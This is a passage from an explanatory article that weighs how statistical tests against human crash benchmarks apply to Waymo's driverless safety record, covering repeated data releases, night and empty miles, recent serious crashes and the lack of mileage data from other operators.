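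These figures can change after publication. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reported the March total as 45 fewer serious crashes, not 47.

Each release is also another look at the data. Under the always-valid bound described earlier, with a consumer's risk of 5%, Waymo would have passed within 50 million miles. Allowing for repeated looks raises the upper bound on its rate of serious crashes from 13% to 21% of the human rate. Repeated looks therefore make little difference to the result for serious injuries, but they could determine the result for deaths.

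### Streets, cities and drivers

Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets that the company selected, in places with little snow. The benchmark covers the same kinds of street, so this does not bias the comparison, but a pass would apply only to similar conditions. Waymo still has too few freeway miles to report results for them, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides the human crash rates for that comparison.

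Waymo's existing record is useful but incomplete evidence of its safety in a new city. Jang estimated how much weight, from 0 to 1, an insurer should give a city's own crash record rather than the average of the others. The weights for the four cities in the study ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, even though the cities had 116 million miles between them. A city where Waymo has not yet driven has no record of its own, so an insurer must rely on how closely that city resembles the others.

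The benchmark may make Waymo look less safe than it is, because it doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but public mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does more of its driving at night than human drivers do, the benchmark crash rate is too low.

Empty cars probably make Waymo's injury record look better. Nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In the IIHS study, 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone inside. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Because airbag crashes fell by the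 same 82% as injury crashes, empty seats can't explain most of the reduction.

But empty miles also add driving to each trip. If half the miles are empty, Waymo has 36% as many injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile as human drivers have per mile, compared with 18% when all its miles are counted. The 36% figure applies to a customer who would otherwise have driven. For a customer who would have taken a human taxi, the comparison should also count the taxi's empty miles between fares.

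The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a vehicle "safe". A regulator might prefer the careful and competent driver of the EU and UK rules as the benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Based on its record, Waymo would pass at a consumer's risk of 5% against any group of drivers whose rate of serious crashes is more than 13% of the average.

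### Crashes since June 2026

The next releases will probably include more serious crashes. In September, an SUV crossed into a Waymo's path in Los Angeles, and the SUV's driver allegedly suffered serious injuries, according to Waymo's report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit another vehicle and then a stationary Waymo, and two of its passengers alleged serious injuries, according to a second report in The Machine Record. On November 16, a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

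If the police classify all three as serious, Waymo will have had as many serious crashes in under five months as in all the years before. The Phoenix crash could count twice, because the comparison counts crashed vehicles. Waymo would then have at least seven serious crashes after about 350 million miles. Human drivers would average 75 over that distance, so the reduction would still be about 91%. But the recent run without a serious crash would end, and if the person in Phoenix died, the test for deaths would become harder to pass.

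### Other operators

No other company, including Zoox and Tesla, publishes enough data to be tested this way. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS judged 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles to be reportable, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

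The same gap affects newer fleets. The Dallas Observer reports that federal regulators are investigating Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas, after 16 crashes in a few months, all with a human monitor in the car. Sixteen crashes would be a good record over 16 million miles but a bad one over 1 million.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it can cover every operator that reports. If rear-end collisions make up a larger share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones, the vehicles might still have a weakness there. But a company's crash rates could all double without changing the mix, so this method can't show whether a fleet is safe.

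Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require operators to report mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Even a small operator could then take a meaningful test. Against Waymo's average benchmark for injury crashes, a zero-failure test with a 5% consumer's risk requires about 800,000 miles. A plan that also limits the producer's risk to 5% for a vehicle twice as safe as the benchmark requires 8.3 million.
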